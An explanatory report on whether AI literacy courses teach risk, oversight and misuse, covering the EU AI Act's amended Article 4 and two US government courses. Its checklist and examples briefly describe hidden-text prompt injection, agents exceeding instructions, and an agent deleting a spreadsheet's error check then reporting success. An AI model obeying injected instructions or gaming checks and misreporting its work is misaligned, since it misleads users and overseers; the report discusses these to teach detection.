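# Do AI literacy programs teach risk and oversight, or only productivity?

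## What AI literacy programs are and how to judge their content

AI literacy programs are courses that teach people outside the technical professions to use artificial intelligence and make sense of what it produces. Governments, employers, schools and AI companies run them, some on a very large scale. The United Kingdom is working with Google, Microsoft and IBM to train 10 million workers by 2030, a target it raised from 7.5 million in January 2026. Beijing alone enrolled about 1.8 million pupils when Chinese cities began to make AI lessons compulsory. Both figures come from Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank, which also reports more than two million enrolments since 2018 in Elements of AI, a free Finnish online course. In September 2026 Canada added free courses for a million workers, students, educators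 and members of the public, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* (2026). In the European Union, organisations that supply or use AI systems have had a legal duty concerning their staff's AI literacy since February 2025.

Interface concludes that governments outside the EU have done little to define AI literacy and more to prepare people to adopt AI, and that company training often puts productivity and tool use first. Its brief cites no survey to support the point about company training, so that point is better read as a claim to test than as a finding.

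Many of the employees such training is meant for already use AI at work. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance. Only 26% of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026).

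These figures matter for safety because the person using a chatbot is very often the only one in a position to notice its mistakes. A developer can test a chatbot and estimate how often it goes wrong on average, but cannot know that the letter a clerk drafted this afternoon gives a customer the wrong refund deadline. The clerk's manager may see only the finished letter, or nothing. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario, based on a reported incident, in which a lawyer uses a chatbot for legal research and copies the output into filings without checking it.

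### Four basic terms

*AI literacy* is the knowledge and skill a non-specialist needs to use AI and judge its results. An office worker with AI literacy knows that a chatbot can summarize a forty-page supplier contract in seconds, and knows which lines of the summary to check against the contract before anyone signs.

Official definitions differ in how much of that second half they include. The US Department of Labor's definition, reproduced in Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026), covers competencies to "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", chiefly generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) presents its framework as voluntary guidance for job centers, colleges and other training bodies. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, which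 announces a joint framework with the OECD, gives a definition for schools that includes "critically evaluating its benefits, risks and ethical implications". The broadest definition is in *A Socio-technical approach to AI literacy*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that makes human oversight one of four dimensions of literacy. All three definitions use some form of the word "evaluate", but that word alone doesn't establish that a definition covers risk or oversight, because it could also describe a worker finding out which chatbot saves the most time.

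A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which an AI system goes wrong. For example, an AI summary of a contract might give the cancellation period as 60 days when the actual period is 30. Li and colleagues use the term more widely, to include what developers and users do wrong. In this report, a user's wrongdoing counts as misuse instead.

*Oversight* is what a person does to check, correct, stop or report an AI system. For example, an office worker opens a contract to check an AI tool's work, corrects the time period, and tells the IT desk that the tool gets dates wrong.

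*Misuse* means using AI deceptively, unlawfully, against the employer's rules, or in a way that exposes confidential data. For example, a colleague might paste the same contract, including its confidential prices, into a personal chatbot account. The harm comes from disclosing the prices, even if the AI returns an excellent summary.

### A ten-item checklist

Comparing a one-hour online module with a school curriculum requires a fixed list of topics. The table below lists five failure modes, three parts of oversight and two kinds of misuse. Its right-hand column gives an exercise that would count as real practice of each topic.

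| | Topic | An exercise that would count as practice |
|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | 1. Fabricated or wrong output | Find the invented source in an AI-written memo |
| | 2. Sycophancy | Put a question neutrally, then again with a wrong assumption built in, and compare the answers |
| | 3. Bias | Change only the name on a job application and compare the two AI assessments |
| | 4. Agents that exceed their instructions or fall for prompt injection | Read an agent's activity log and mark the step nobody asked for |
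| | 5. Models that deceive or game tests | Compare an AI's report of finished work with the files themselves |
| Oversight | 6. How to check an output | Trace every figure in a summary back to its source |
| | 7. Automation bias | Write down an answer, see AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and review each change of mind |
| | 8. When to stop or override the AI, and where to report a problem | Halt a task midway and file a report through the employer's channel |
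| Misuse | 9. Exposure of confidential data | Sort real documents by whether they may go into a chatbot |
| | 10. Deceptive, unlawful or forbidden use | Judge borderline cases against the employer's own rules |

*Fabricated output*, usually called hallucination, is a false statement, figure or citation that an AI presents as fact. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user, so a manager who asks why a weak plan is strong will probably get arguments in its favor. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out several steps by itself, such as editing files or sending messages, so it can act on an error before anyone has seen it.

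*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in a document, web page or message that cause an AI to act against its user's wishes. Li and colleagues used a harmless form of it to detect chatbot-written answers in their survey. Below each open question, they put an instruction in small white text to mention "Nexis", an AI tool that does not exist. Human participants could not see this text, but anyone who copied the question into a chatbot would copy the instruction too, and the word "Nexis" in the answer would reveal that they had used one. An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in an invoice the same way.

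Item 5 is the least familiar to office staff. An agent told to make a spreadsheet pass its error check might delete the check and report success. The report would look fine, so staff would have to inspect the spreadsheet to find the problem.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. It leads to over-reliance, which is accepting wrong AI advice. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice, and a course made up only of warnings could well cause it. Good teaching of item 7 has to address both errors.

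A program can treat each item at one of four levels. At the lowest level, the item is *absent*. It is *named* if the materials only mention it, for example by saying that AI can make mistakes. It is *explained* if learners find out why it happens, for example, that a chatbot predicts a likely response from patterns in its training data, so an invented citation can look just like a real one. It is *practised* if learners have to do something about it and find out whether they succeeded.

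The step from explaining a risk to practising how to handle it matters most, because a general warning does not tell anyone which sentence is wrong. The office worker who knows that AI can fabricate output still has to decide whether to open the contract, and then has to find the wrong line. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), which describes a university course, argues that attending a workshop on AI risks does not give students the discipline to verify sources in a literature review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (2026) likewise calls for practice in protecting data and testing outputs, beyond "a weekend crash course". Both papers argue for particular programs, so they are weaker evidence than a measurement of whether practice changes what people catch.

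The checklist is this report's own tool for comparing very different programs, and no regulator or standards body uses it. Six of its items (1, 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have clear counterparts in the training tiers that Interface proposes. Those tiers range from general awareness for all staff, through checking and escalation for regular users, to monitoring and overriding for people who oversee high-risk systems. Interface does not name sycophancy, agents, deceptive models or automation bias in the tiers, though its general phrase about failure modes could cover them.

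As the tiers also show, not everyone needs all ten items in the same depth. Someone who only asks a chatbot to polish emails doesn't need to learn much about agents. Like any flat list, though, the checklist gives every item equal weight. It also leaves out matters that many people count as risks of AI, such as job losses, energy use and the way developers gather data, because a user can't do much about them while working.

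Course documents are also limited as evidence. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026), a study of public materials from US courses, cautions that such documents cannot show how instructors taught, how students used AI or how well the courses worked. An instructor may cover prompt injection without listing it on the syllabus, or skip a listed topic for lack of time.

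### Four kinds of outcome

A program's content is separate from its results, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose a firm trains 5,000 employees not to paste client data into public chatbots. If 4,800 finish the module, that is *completion*. If a quiz shows that most can pick out the confidential files from a list, that is *knowledge*. If the firm's network logs then show fewer uploads of client files, that is a change in *behaviour*. The result that matters most to the clients is *harm avoided*, meaning fewer of their records in the wrong hands.

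Any of these can improve without the next one improving. Staff can finish a module without learning from it, and people who pass the quiz may still paste in the file when a deadline is close. Harm is the hardest to measure because serious incidents are rare in any one organisation. A firm that had two leaks last year and one this year cannot tell whether the drop came from training or chance.

Programs mostly document completion, and official guidance may keep it that way. Under Interface's proposal, an awareness-training record would be enough for general staff, and regular users would need training records with a written rationale. Only people who operate or oversee high-risk systems would need a documented competence assessment. However, Interface argues that assessments should supplement completion records, and that governments should hold off on certificates until there is a validated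 way to measure AI literacy, because certificates issued today could become a box-ticking exercise. The existing measurement tools are not ready for this use. A 2024 review by Lintner, which the brief cites, found that researchers had designed the validated scales for students and the general population, had tested few beyond basic validity, and had tested none across cultures.

In *Knowing how to use AI tools is not the same*, an opinion article about colleges, Pham (2026) proposes judging every program by what students can do afterward. That is a better standard than completion, but it doesn't specify what students should be able to do. A course that taught students to use chatbots quickly and fluently would meet it, even if it never taught them to find errors.

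### What ordinary users already know

How much a program adds depends on what its learners already knew. Li and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025, using 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Roughly half read only about a way to use it, such as asking for nut-free recipes, and wrote down something that could go wrong. The others also read about a failure, such as a recipe containing a cereal with nuts, and rated how likely it was in real life.

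When participants were asked what could go wrong, 26.7% of their answers described fabricated or false statements and 27.8% described results that were poor in some other way. Few mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use AI competently and still be unaware of problems that start before the tool reaches them.

The evidence here is stronger for awareness of risks than for ignorance of them. Participants only had to name "something" that could go wrong, so someone who mentioned a made-up fact had no reason to add data collection. Most scenarios also had participants picture themselves as the user, which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, may have kept them from thinking of users as a source of harm. When a scenario described misuse, people readily recognised it. Everyone who read about pupils handing in AI-written essays rated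 that misuse very likely.

What participants worried about depended far more on the stakes of the task than on the type of failure. In two scenarios with the same failure, a lapse of common sense, they thought of wasted time and false beliefs when it spoiled a trivia quiz, but of injury when it put nuts into an allergic guest's dinner. One would not have asked an AI about the dinner at all because "It could be life and death". Li and colleagues take this as a reason to build teaching around failure modes, since no course can list every setting where a failure might do damage. It is also a reason to set the exercises in the learner's own job, where the stakes are easy to see.

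When asked who should deal with AI's potential harms, 48.9% of respondents named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, and only 11.6% named users. That is a reasonable view of AI's harms as a whole, but regulators and developers are not there to check the letter before the clerk sends it.

The sample probably knew more than the general public. Of the participants, 93% had used generative AI and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults who had used ChatGPT in a Pew Research Center survey. Even so, a program that only names fabricated output tells many people like these something they have already noticed. The survey offers almost no guidance on three of the other failure modes on the checklist. Sycophancy appears only as an example in the category of poor output, and no scenario involves an agent acting on its own or a model deceiving its user.

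## The European Union's legal duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, goes somewhat further than obliging employers to mention that chatbots make things up. That alone would add little, since many of the people Li and colleagues surveyed already knew it. Interface describes Article 4 as the first binding AI literacy duty to cover a whole economy. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025, but lawmakers softened it in July 2026, days before national authorities were due to start enforcing it.

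The duty falls on *providers*, which develop AI systems, and on *deployers*, which use them at work. A plumbing firm whose office manager uses a chatbot to answer customers is a deployer. According to *AI literacy*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, the duty applies to organisations of any size and in any sector, and extends to contractors who use AI on their behalf.

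Article 3(56) defines AI literacy, the term used in Article 4, as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of "the opportunities and risks of AI and possible harm it can cause". On a plain reading, a course on writing better prompts that never covered harm would not develop AI literacy under this definition. But the definition doesn't list specific failures or oversight tasks, so an employer could take "risks" to mean invented citations, copyright claims or job losses, and teach only one of them.

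### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

The original Article 4 required organisations to do their best to reach "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Lawmakers did not define "sufficient", and according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), the Act "gives little away on what compliance would look like".

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed dropping organisations' duty as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission and the member states would instead have had to encourage organisations to support AI literacy, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

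The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a slide presentation for member states' officials, gives the reasoning. The duty was vague, yet authorities could enforce it with fines. The Commission had considered deleting Article 4, but that would have made literacy less prominent in the Act. Specifying the duty in detail looked difficult because suitable measures vary so much with a firm's size, sector and systems. Keeping the wording but ruling out sanctions would probably have undermined the duty's purpose. According to the slides, existing training programs would not suffer, since firms would still be encouraged to run them. The slides contain no evidence for that prediction, although the case for dropping the duty depended heavily on it.

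Two EU data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), disagreed the same month. They recommended keeping the organisations' duty and said any new task for governments should complement it.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that governments were split in their written comments from February. Germany complained that the duty had caused "too many uncertainties among businesses". Estonia opposed moving responsibility away from firms and redrafted the article so that firms would still have to act, with governments helping. Slovenia wanted everyone who works with AI to have basic knowledge of how it works, what its limits are and how it can affect human rights. Sweden wanted the text to specify budget neutrality, which suggests that firms might have received little encouragement.

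The Council, which represents national governments, largely kept the Commission's proposal in its position of 13 March, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) reported that literacy was a central point of contention in Parliament's committees. Parliament's position kept an obligation on organisations, and the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 569 votes for it, 45 against and 23 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole package, so the margin is weak evidence of their views on literacy. Cuatrecasas finds that the final wording on literacy follows Parliament's formula almost word for word.

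The table compares the old text, as the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces it, with the text now in force, as the Bundesnetzagentur quotes it.

| | From 2 February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers |
| What they must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
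| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same |
| What they must take into account | People's knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom they use the system | The same |
| Level required | "Sufficient" | No duty to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and member states must support organisations, especially smaller ones. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The AI Board, which brings the member states together, must recommend common objectives. |

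The new wording changes the standard from what people know to what the organisation does. Suppose a clerk at an insurance company sends a customer an AI-written letter that contains an invented policy term. An authority could have considered whether the clerk knew enough under the old text, but under the new text it would consider whether the insurer had taken measures suited to the clerk's job.

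In practice the gap between the old duty and the new text is narrower. The old duty only required organisations to act to their "best extent", and in 2025 the European Commission told employers in *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers, that they did not have to measure staff knowledge or obtain certificates. National authorities were to begin supervision on 2 August 2026, six days after the new text took effect, so they will probably never have to decide what "sufficient" meant in the old duty.

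### What an employer has to do now

Employers must take some measure to support AI literacy, but they can choose which one. The Bundesnetzagentur expects organisations to give staff a general understanding of AI, to consider whether they develop AI or only use it, to weigh the risks of each system in its context, and to keep up with changes. They don't have to appoint an AI officer, buy a certified course or follow a standard format. The regulator recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results.

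The European Commission's questions and answers contained much the same list in 2025, before the Commission updated them for the new text. In that earlier version, the Commission also cautioned that telling staff to read a system's instructions would in many cases be insufficient. It named one failure mode, saying that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should tell them about the specific risks, "for example hallucination".

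That rates fabricated output as *named* on the ten-item checklist. The Commission's document covered oversight only in general terms, stating that a person who reviews an AI's work needs skills suited to the system. It did not explain how to check an answer, when to override a system or where to report a fault, and it did not mention sycophancy, agents, deceptive models, automation bias or confidential data. The German page contains no specific failure mode either, but it suggests teaching risks through use cases or role play, which is closer to practice than anything in the Commission's document.

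The Commission says it keeps the requirements loose because AI is a broad topic and changes fast. That is a good reason not to prescribe lessons on particular tools, but a weaker one for leaving out lessons on checking AI output, since people need to compare a figure in a summary with its source whichever model wrote the summary.

The Commission maintains a public repository of training practices that employers can use as models. In the first edition, the EU AI Office (2025), the Commission's department for AI, sorted entries by whether organisations had fully rolled them out, partly rolled them out or only planned them. The repository has since grown to more than 40 examples, including courses, workshops and peer learning, according to the European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*. Organisations submit their own descriptions, which the AI Office checks for transparency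 and reliability. Publication does not mean that the Office has endorsed or evaluated a practice, and a firm that copies one is not presumed to comply with the AI literacy duty.

The repository contains only what organisations volunteered to describe. A typical employer may do much less, and the Commission has not tested whether any of the 40 programs helped staff to catch errors. The repository may change under the amended Article 4, which requires the Commission to publish examples of how to comply. The Commission had always declined to present the repository's entries as such examples.

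### Who enforces the duty

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise compliance with Article 4, and national law sets the penalties. According to the European Commission, any penalty must be proportionate and is more likely if an incident is proven to have resulted from a lack of training. People who are harmed may be able to sue under national law, although the AI Act itself creates no right to compensation. The Bundesnetzagentur says the Act does not require authorities to carry out regular advance checks. A firm's training record will therefore matter mostly after something has gone wrong.

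Neither the German guidance nor Interface's brief of August 2026 reports a fine or any other enforcement action under Article 4, which is unsurprising so soon after supervision began. Compliance figures are also missing. Interface cites Eurostat data showing that 20% of EU enterprises with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, but does not say how many had done anything about literacy. Without that count, it is impossible to tell whether eighteen months of the original duty changed what firms teach.

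### Two employees at one bank

Interface's three tiers are meant to help employers plan how to meet Article 4. A worker's tier depends on how they use AI, regardless of job title or seniority, and changes when that use changes. At a hypothetical bank, an accountant who uses a chatbot and a colleague who oversees a credit-scoring system would be in different tiers.

The accountant uses the chatbot every day to draft notes on the accounts. Because the tool is integral to the job, the accountant belongs in the middle tier. The bank would teach what this chatbot does well and badly, how to verify its answers, what to disclose about its use and when to escalate a problem. As an exercise, it could give the accountant a draft that puts bad-debt losses at €1.2 million when the ledger shows €2.1 million, and see whether the accountant finds the discrepancy. The bank would then keep a record of the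 training and a written explanation of why it fits the role.

The colleague's system scores loan applicants, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk, so the colleague belongs in the top tier. The tiers are cumulative, so the colleague needs everything the accountant needs and must also be able to detect bias, decide when to override a score and notice drift, a gradual loss of accuracy that might set in when new kinds of applicant appear. The bank could test this by giving the colleague past applications, some with wrong scores, and counting the errors the colleague misses and the correct scores the colleague overturns. Interface would have the bank document such an assessment and review it at least once a year, or whenever the system changes.

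The law will eventually distinguish these two employees more sharply than the tiers do. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can monitor, override and stop them, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 26 obliges the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That standard still concerns the person, so a bank that had run a course would not meet it if the colleague could not spot a bad score afterwards or had no power to reverse one. Neither article applies to the accountant's chatbot, so Article 4 is the only training duty in the Act that protects people from the accountant's mistakes.

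The Omnibus postponed the stronger duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Cuatrecasas points out that systems lawfully on the market by then can continue without additional obligations unless their design changes significantly. If the bank bought its scoring system in 2025, the colleague might work under Article 4 alone for years.

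The tiers handle occasional users less well. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a year stays in the bottom tier, where a record of awareness training is enough, even if one of those uses is to write a dismissal letter. And if the accountant lets an agent post entries straight to the ledger, Interface's rules don't clearly move the accountant up a tier, even though errors would then reach the books before anyone had read the entries.

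Interface's advice to build a validated test before issuing certificates makes sense for both employees. A test is validated when researchers have shown that it measures what it should, for example that accountants who score well catch more of a chatbot's errors. EU institutions may not wait for such evidence, at least for schools. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reported plans for pupils' certificates in November.

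### Small firms and the case for a binding minimum

Most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and the burden on them was a main reason for the change. Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, refers to data on that burden but gives no figure. The concern is still plausible, because a ten-person firm may have no lawyer to judge what "sufficient" means, and fear of a fine may push it to buy whatever course a consultant calls compliant.

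A draft recital in the Council of the EU's compromise text criticised the old duty as a one-size-fits-all solution. This argument is less convincing, because the old Article 4 already told organisations to take account of their own staff and context. Money may not be the main obstacle, since the Bundesnetzagentur lists free courses and a network of about 100 instructors who support small firms in Germany. AI Campus, which provides free courses, welcomed the amendment as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026). The remaining obstacles are staff time and uncertainty about what the authorities will accept.

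The case for a binding rule depends on what firms would do without one. Recital 8 calls literacy a "strategic priority" regardless of what the regulations require, but firms have more reason to teach skills that save them time than skills that protect other people. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund deadline, the customer loses the refund, and the firm may never hear about it. Encouragement alone would therefore probably have produced more lessons on productivity than on checking AI output.

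The amended duty is binding, but it sets hardly any minimum content. A firm could plausibly meet it with a prompting workshop and one slide on hallucination. Portugal had wanted the Commission to specify common principles and minimum elements for literacy measures across the EU, and Interface would like a European benchmark of core content for each tier. The AI Board could still recommend minimum content when it adopts its common objectives, although its recommendations support the Commission and governments and would not bind firms. A ten-person firm would find it easier to follow a short list (tracing figures to their source, keeping client files out of public chatbots, knowing whom to tell when the tool gets something wrong) than to work out for itself what "support" means. A short list would also reduce the uncertainty Germany complained about.

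## Two United States government courses, lesson by lesson

The US government has set out what an AI literacy course should contain, which the EU has so far left open. The US Department of Labor published its *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* on 13 February 2026 as an outline for anyone who trains workers. Less than six weeks later it launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free course for the general public that follows the outline. The Department of Commerce requires its own employees to take a very different course. Both courses are short and their full text is public, so readers can go through them with the ten-item checklist and see which lines earn which rating.

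### What the Labor Department wants trainers to cover

The framework is voluntary, but the U.S. Department of Labor sent it to state workforce agencies, recipients of its training grants, and other organizations that reach many people who are looking for work or changing jobs. The department has since announced a partnership with the National Science Foundation and plans to add AI literacy to registered apprenticeships, according to HR Brew's *AI literacy is popular at the DOL* (2026).

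The framework has five content areas (understanding how AI works, exploring its uses, prompting it, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly), each with five examples of content. By a generous count, 12 of the 25 examples concern limits, checking or responsible use. These are all ten examples under evaluating outputs and responsible use, plus two from the first area, on hallucinations and on where human judgment is still essential. The other 13 cover how AI works, what to use it for and how to phrase a request.

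On a closer reading, only nine or ten of the 12 examples are about risk. Two of the examples on evaluating outputs, whether a text is complete and clear and whether it serves the team's strategy, are about quality. A press release with an invented sales figure could meet both criteria. Applying human judgment, another example in the same area, could mean catching an error or just improving the style.

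Six checklist topics appear among the 25: fabricated output, how to check it, over-reliance, reporting a problem, confidential data, and misuse such as plagiarism or impersonation. None of the 25 covers sycophancy, bias, agents or deceptive models. One example under prompting comes close to sycophancy because it covers how word choice affects results, but it is about vague wording. A manager who asks why a weak plan is strong has asked a clear question that rests on a false assumption.

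The framework's advice on teaching methods is better than its list of topics. The first of its seven delivery principles is hands-on use, and the suggested exercises include trying out badly written prompts, getting live feedback and comparing AI work with human work. The comparison exercise could teach people to notice errors. But the framework never suggests practice with incorrect AI answers, so a college could follow it closely for a whole term without giving students an AI summary that contains a mistake.

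The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the framework. In *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace*, Howell (2026) praises it as "unashamedly instrumental". The framework helps workers use AI safely and stay productive, and it leaves aside the civic and rights-based aims of European and UNESCO programs. Howell argues more broadly that the risks come from inappropriate use of AI and that education deals with them better than regulation. One of Howell's examples is a Deloitte report to an Australian government department, which contained phantom citations and cost the firm up to A$300,000 in fees.

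To substitute for regulation, though, education has to change what people do when they are busy. Professionals who file a report full of invented citations may well have heard that chatbots invent citations, but they didn't check the ones in their report. The case for education over regulation depends on a course making them check, and Howell offers no evidence that it would.

### Seven days by text message

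Anyone in the United States can start "Make America AI-Ready" by texting the word READY to a five-digit number. A lesson arrives each day for a week and takes about ten minutes. The US Department of Labor chose text messages so that people without a laptop or a good internet connection could take part, and it worked with Arist, a company that specialises in text-message courses. The department told Axios that it designed the course for people "a little fearful of or unsure about AI" (*Labor Department launches AI literacy course*, 2026). That explains much of the tone, because a course for nervous beginners has to make AI look approachable before it can say much about what goes wrong.

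*Make America AI Ready*, a Princeton University review (Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026), calls the course a useful start and reproduces its lessons, quizzes and daily challenges. The table lists each day's contents.

| Day | Main lesson | Content on risk or checking | Daily challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI finds patterns and makes predictions | AI can sound confident and be wrong | Play a Google game in which AI guesses what you are drawing |
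| 2 | AI studies examples, predicts and improves with feedback | Hallucination, inherited bias, human responsibility | Ask a chatbot for a comic "roast" of yourself |
| 3 | Clear prompts give better results | None | Make a funny song with an AI music tool |
| 4 | A good prompt has a goal, context and expectations | None | Photograph your fridge or a room and ask for recipes or criticism |
| 5 | Five roles AI can play, with a list of tools | Higher stakes call for more human judgment | Give a chatbot a problem from work and ask for three approaches |
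| 6 | Review and refine what AI produces | Four questions to ask of any output, out-of-date answers, fake images | Ask for local restaurants, then refine and fact-check the list |
| 7 | Protect, verify, use judgment, partner | Private data, caution matched to the stakes | Ask a chatbot for a plan to use AI in your work or life |

The first two days contain the best explanation of fabricated output in either course. Learners read that a chatbot predicts which words are likely to follow other words, so it can state something false with total confidence or cite a source that doesn't exist. That earns a rating of *explained* because it tells a beginner why a confident tone is no evidence of accuracy. Bias gets a single sentence, which explains that AI picks up human biases because it learns from human data.

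One quiz question on day 2 concerns a colleague who submits an AI-written report containing a made-up statistic without reading it. The correct answer is that the colleague is responsible. Castleman and colleagues consider this one of the most important messages of the course, and they praise the course for repeating it on later days, along with the advice to check AI output. They also commend the course for being honest about what AI gets wrong. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, found that it does a good job of stressing the need to verify, according to Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026), an NPR story.

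Day 3 undoes some of this. Learners read that better results are "completely in your control", and a quiz question describes a friend who tried AI once and got useless junk. The correct answer is that the friend's prompt was probably too vague. That is often the reason, but a clerk can ask clearly for a refund deadline and still get the wrong date. Someone who has learned that bad answers come from bad prompts will probably reword the question, and the second answer may be better written but still wrong.

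Day 5 has a similar problem. It tells learners that AI supplies 80% of a piece of work, and that their own personality and judgment supply the last 20%, which makes it relevant to their situation. That is a fair description of writing a birthday message, but checking a legal filing could take longer than the rest of the work, and a lawyer who treats it as a finishing touch can end up submitting invented cases to a judge.

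The strongest practical lesson comes on day 6. Learners get four questions to ask of any output: whether it is accurate, complete, and relevant, and whether it makes sense as a whole. A quiz question then describes someone who follows a chatbot's tip for Mexican food and finds a nail salon, because the restaurant had closed after the AI's training data ended. Castleman and colleagues single out this example as memorable. In that day's challenge, learners ask a chatbot for the best restaurants nearby and fact-check the answers. This is a good exercise because the output is real, and learners know the neighborhood and can call a restaurant to check whether it is still open.

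It is also the only one of the seven daily challenges that includes any checking, and it falls just short of the *practised* level. Fact-checking is the last of five things to do with the answer, after redirecting it, filling gaps, clarifying and tightening. Nobody checks whether the learner has done it, and nothing alerts a learner who skips it.

The quizzes don't make up for that. The published text contains 21 questions, and about eight of them deal with reliability, responsibility or private data. These all describe a situation in words, and none shows learners an AI answer and asks them to find the error in it. Castleman and colleagues criticise the wrong options as absurd, for instance that AI makes things up to test you or that its internet connection was slow. When they gave right and wrong answers to the same question, the replies were similar or identical. A learner who had understood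 nothing could finish the week without realising it, and the course provider might not notice either.

The text-message format allows practice in finding AI errors. A single message could contain a two-line notice from a landlord and an AI summary that gets the date wrong, and ask which word to correct. The course's reply could then show the error.

### Private data, shared first and forbidden later

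On the last day, learners read that they should never give an AI tool passwords, Social Security numbers, medical records or confidential work data. Castleman and colleagues list four conflicts between this advice and earlier lessons. Day 3 invites learners to use photos, documents and recordings of their own voice. Day 4 recommends pasting in a résumé and a list of monthly expenses, and describes giving AI your own data as a "power move". Day 5 suggests asking about medical symptoms, and day 6 tells learners to share their address to find a restaurant.

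These four are not equally serious. The restaurant prompt in the lesson text asks only for "your area", and a résumé isn't on the forbidden list. Monthly expenses and symptoms come much closer to what day 7 rules out. The day 5 challenge, which Castleman and colleagues don't mention, is worse than any of these. It invites learners to take a problem they are facing at work, put it into their favorite AI tool and "add details". For a nurse or a payroll clerk, those details are very likely confidential, and the course doesn't teach the rule against putting confidential data into outside AI tools until two days later.

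The framework has a milder form of the same tension, listing supplying relevant data under prompting and protecting sensitive data under responsible use. Castleman and colleagues attribute the tension to the fact that AI tools become more useful when they have more information about you. They recommend moving the privacy lesson earlier, explaining settings such as temporary chats, and replacing the flat prohibition with a basic explanation of what could go wrong. The course already gives the right advice on day 7, "share the task, not the secrets". If it had come on day 4, learners could have done the expenses exercise without entering their account numbers or the name of their bank.

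The conflict matters because what people do in the course will probably shape their habits more than what they read. Someone who takes the whole course uses personal material on several days and spends a minute or two reading about why they shouldn't.

### What the text course leaves out

*Can the Department of Labor's AI Readiness Course Make America AI Ready?*, a review by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that sells outplacement and executive coaching, finds the course a credible introduction. It also points out that the course never covers sycophancy, a gap that the Princeton review does not raise and that matters to anyone who uses AI for research, decisions or a second opinion. Yet Day 5 lists "decision support" among AI's five roles and describes it as comparing options and weighing pros and cons.

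The omission is especially odd because day 2 contains half of the explanation. It tells learners that when they like a response, the AI "learns that approach worked". One more sentence could have explained that people tend to like responses that agree with them, so a system that learns from approval will also learn some flattery.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas also points out that the course relies on critical thinking it doesn't build. The reminder to check helps workers who can already spot a doubtful claim, but it does little for those who can't, who are most at risk. The firm recommends that employers add hands-on training for particular roles. It sells coaching, so it has some interest in finding that workers need more of it, but the lesson text supports its criticism, with a list of questions to ask and almost no practice in answering them.

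Agents, prompt injection and deceptive models are also missing. Learners who have never used a chatbot can reasonably study agents later, but the account of honesty is harder to defend. On day 1, learners read that AI "isn't lying; it's guessing". That describes an invented statistic well, but it prepares them poorly for an AI that reports a task as finished when it has only made the task look finished.

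Michigan Public reports that Caulfield found the course's tone "a little too rosy" in places, particularly in its reminders of how much time AI would save. It also reports a more dangerous mistake. The course links to a video of 101 ways to use AI, one of which is asking a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat. Under the rule taught on day 7, learners should always verify a high-stakes decision like this, but those who follow the link earlier see the suggestion before they learn the rule. The department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, declined to answer questions about it.

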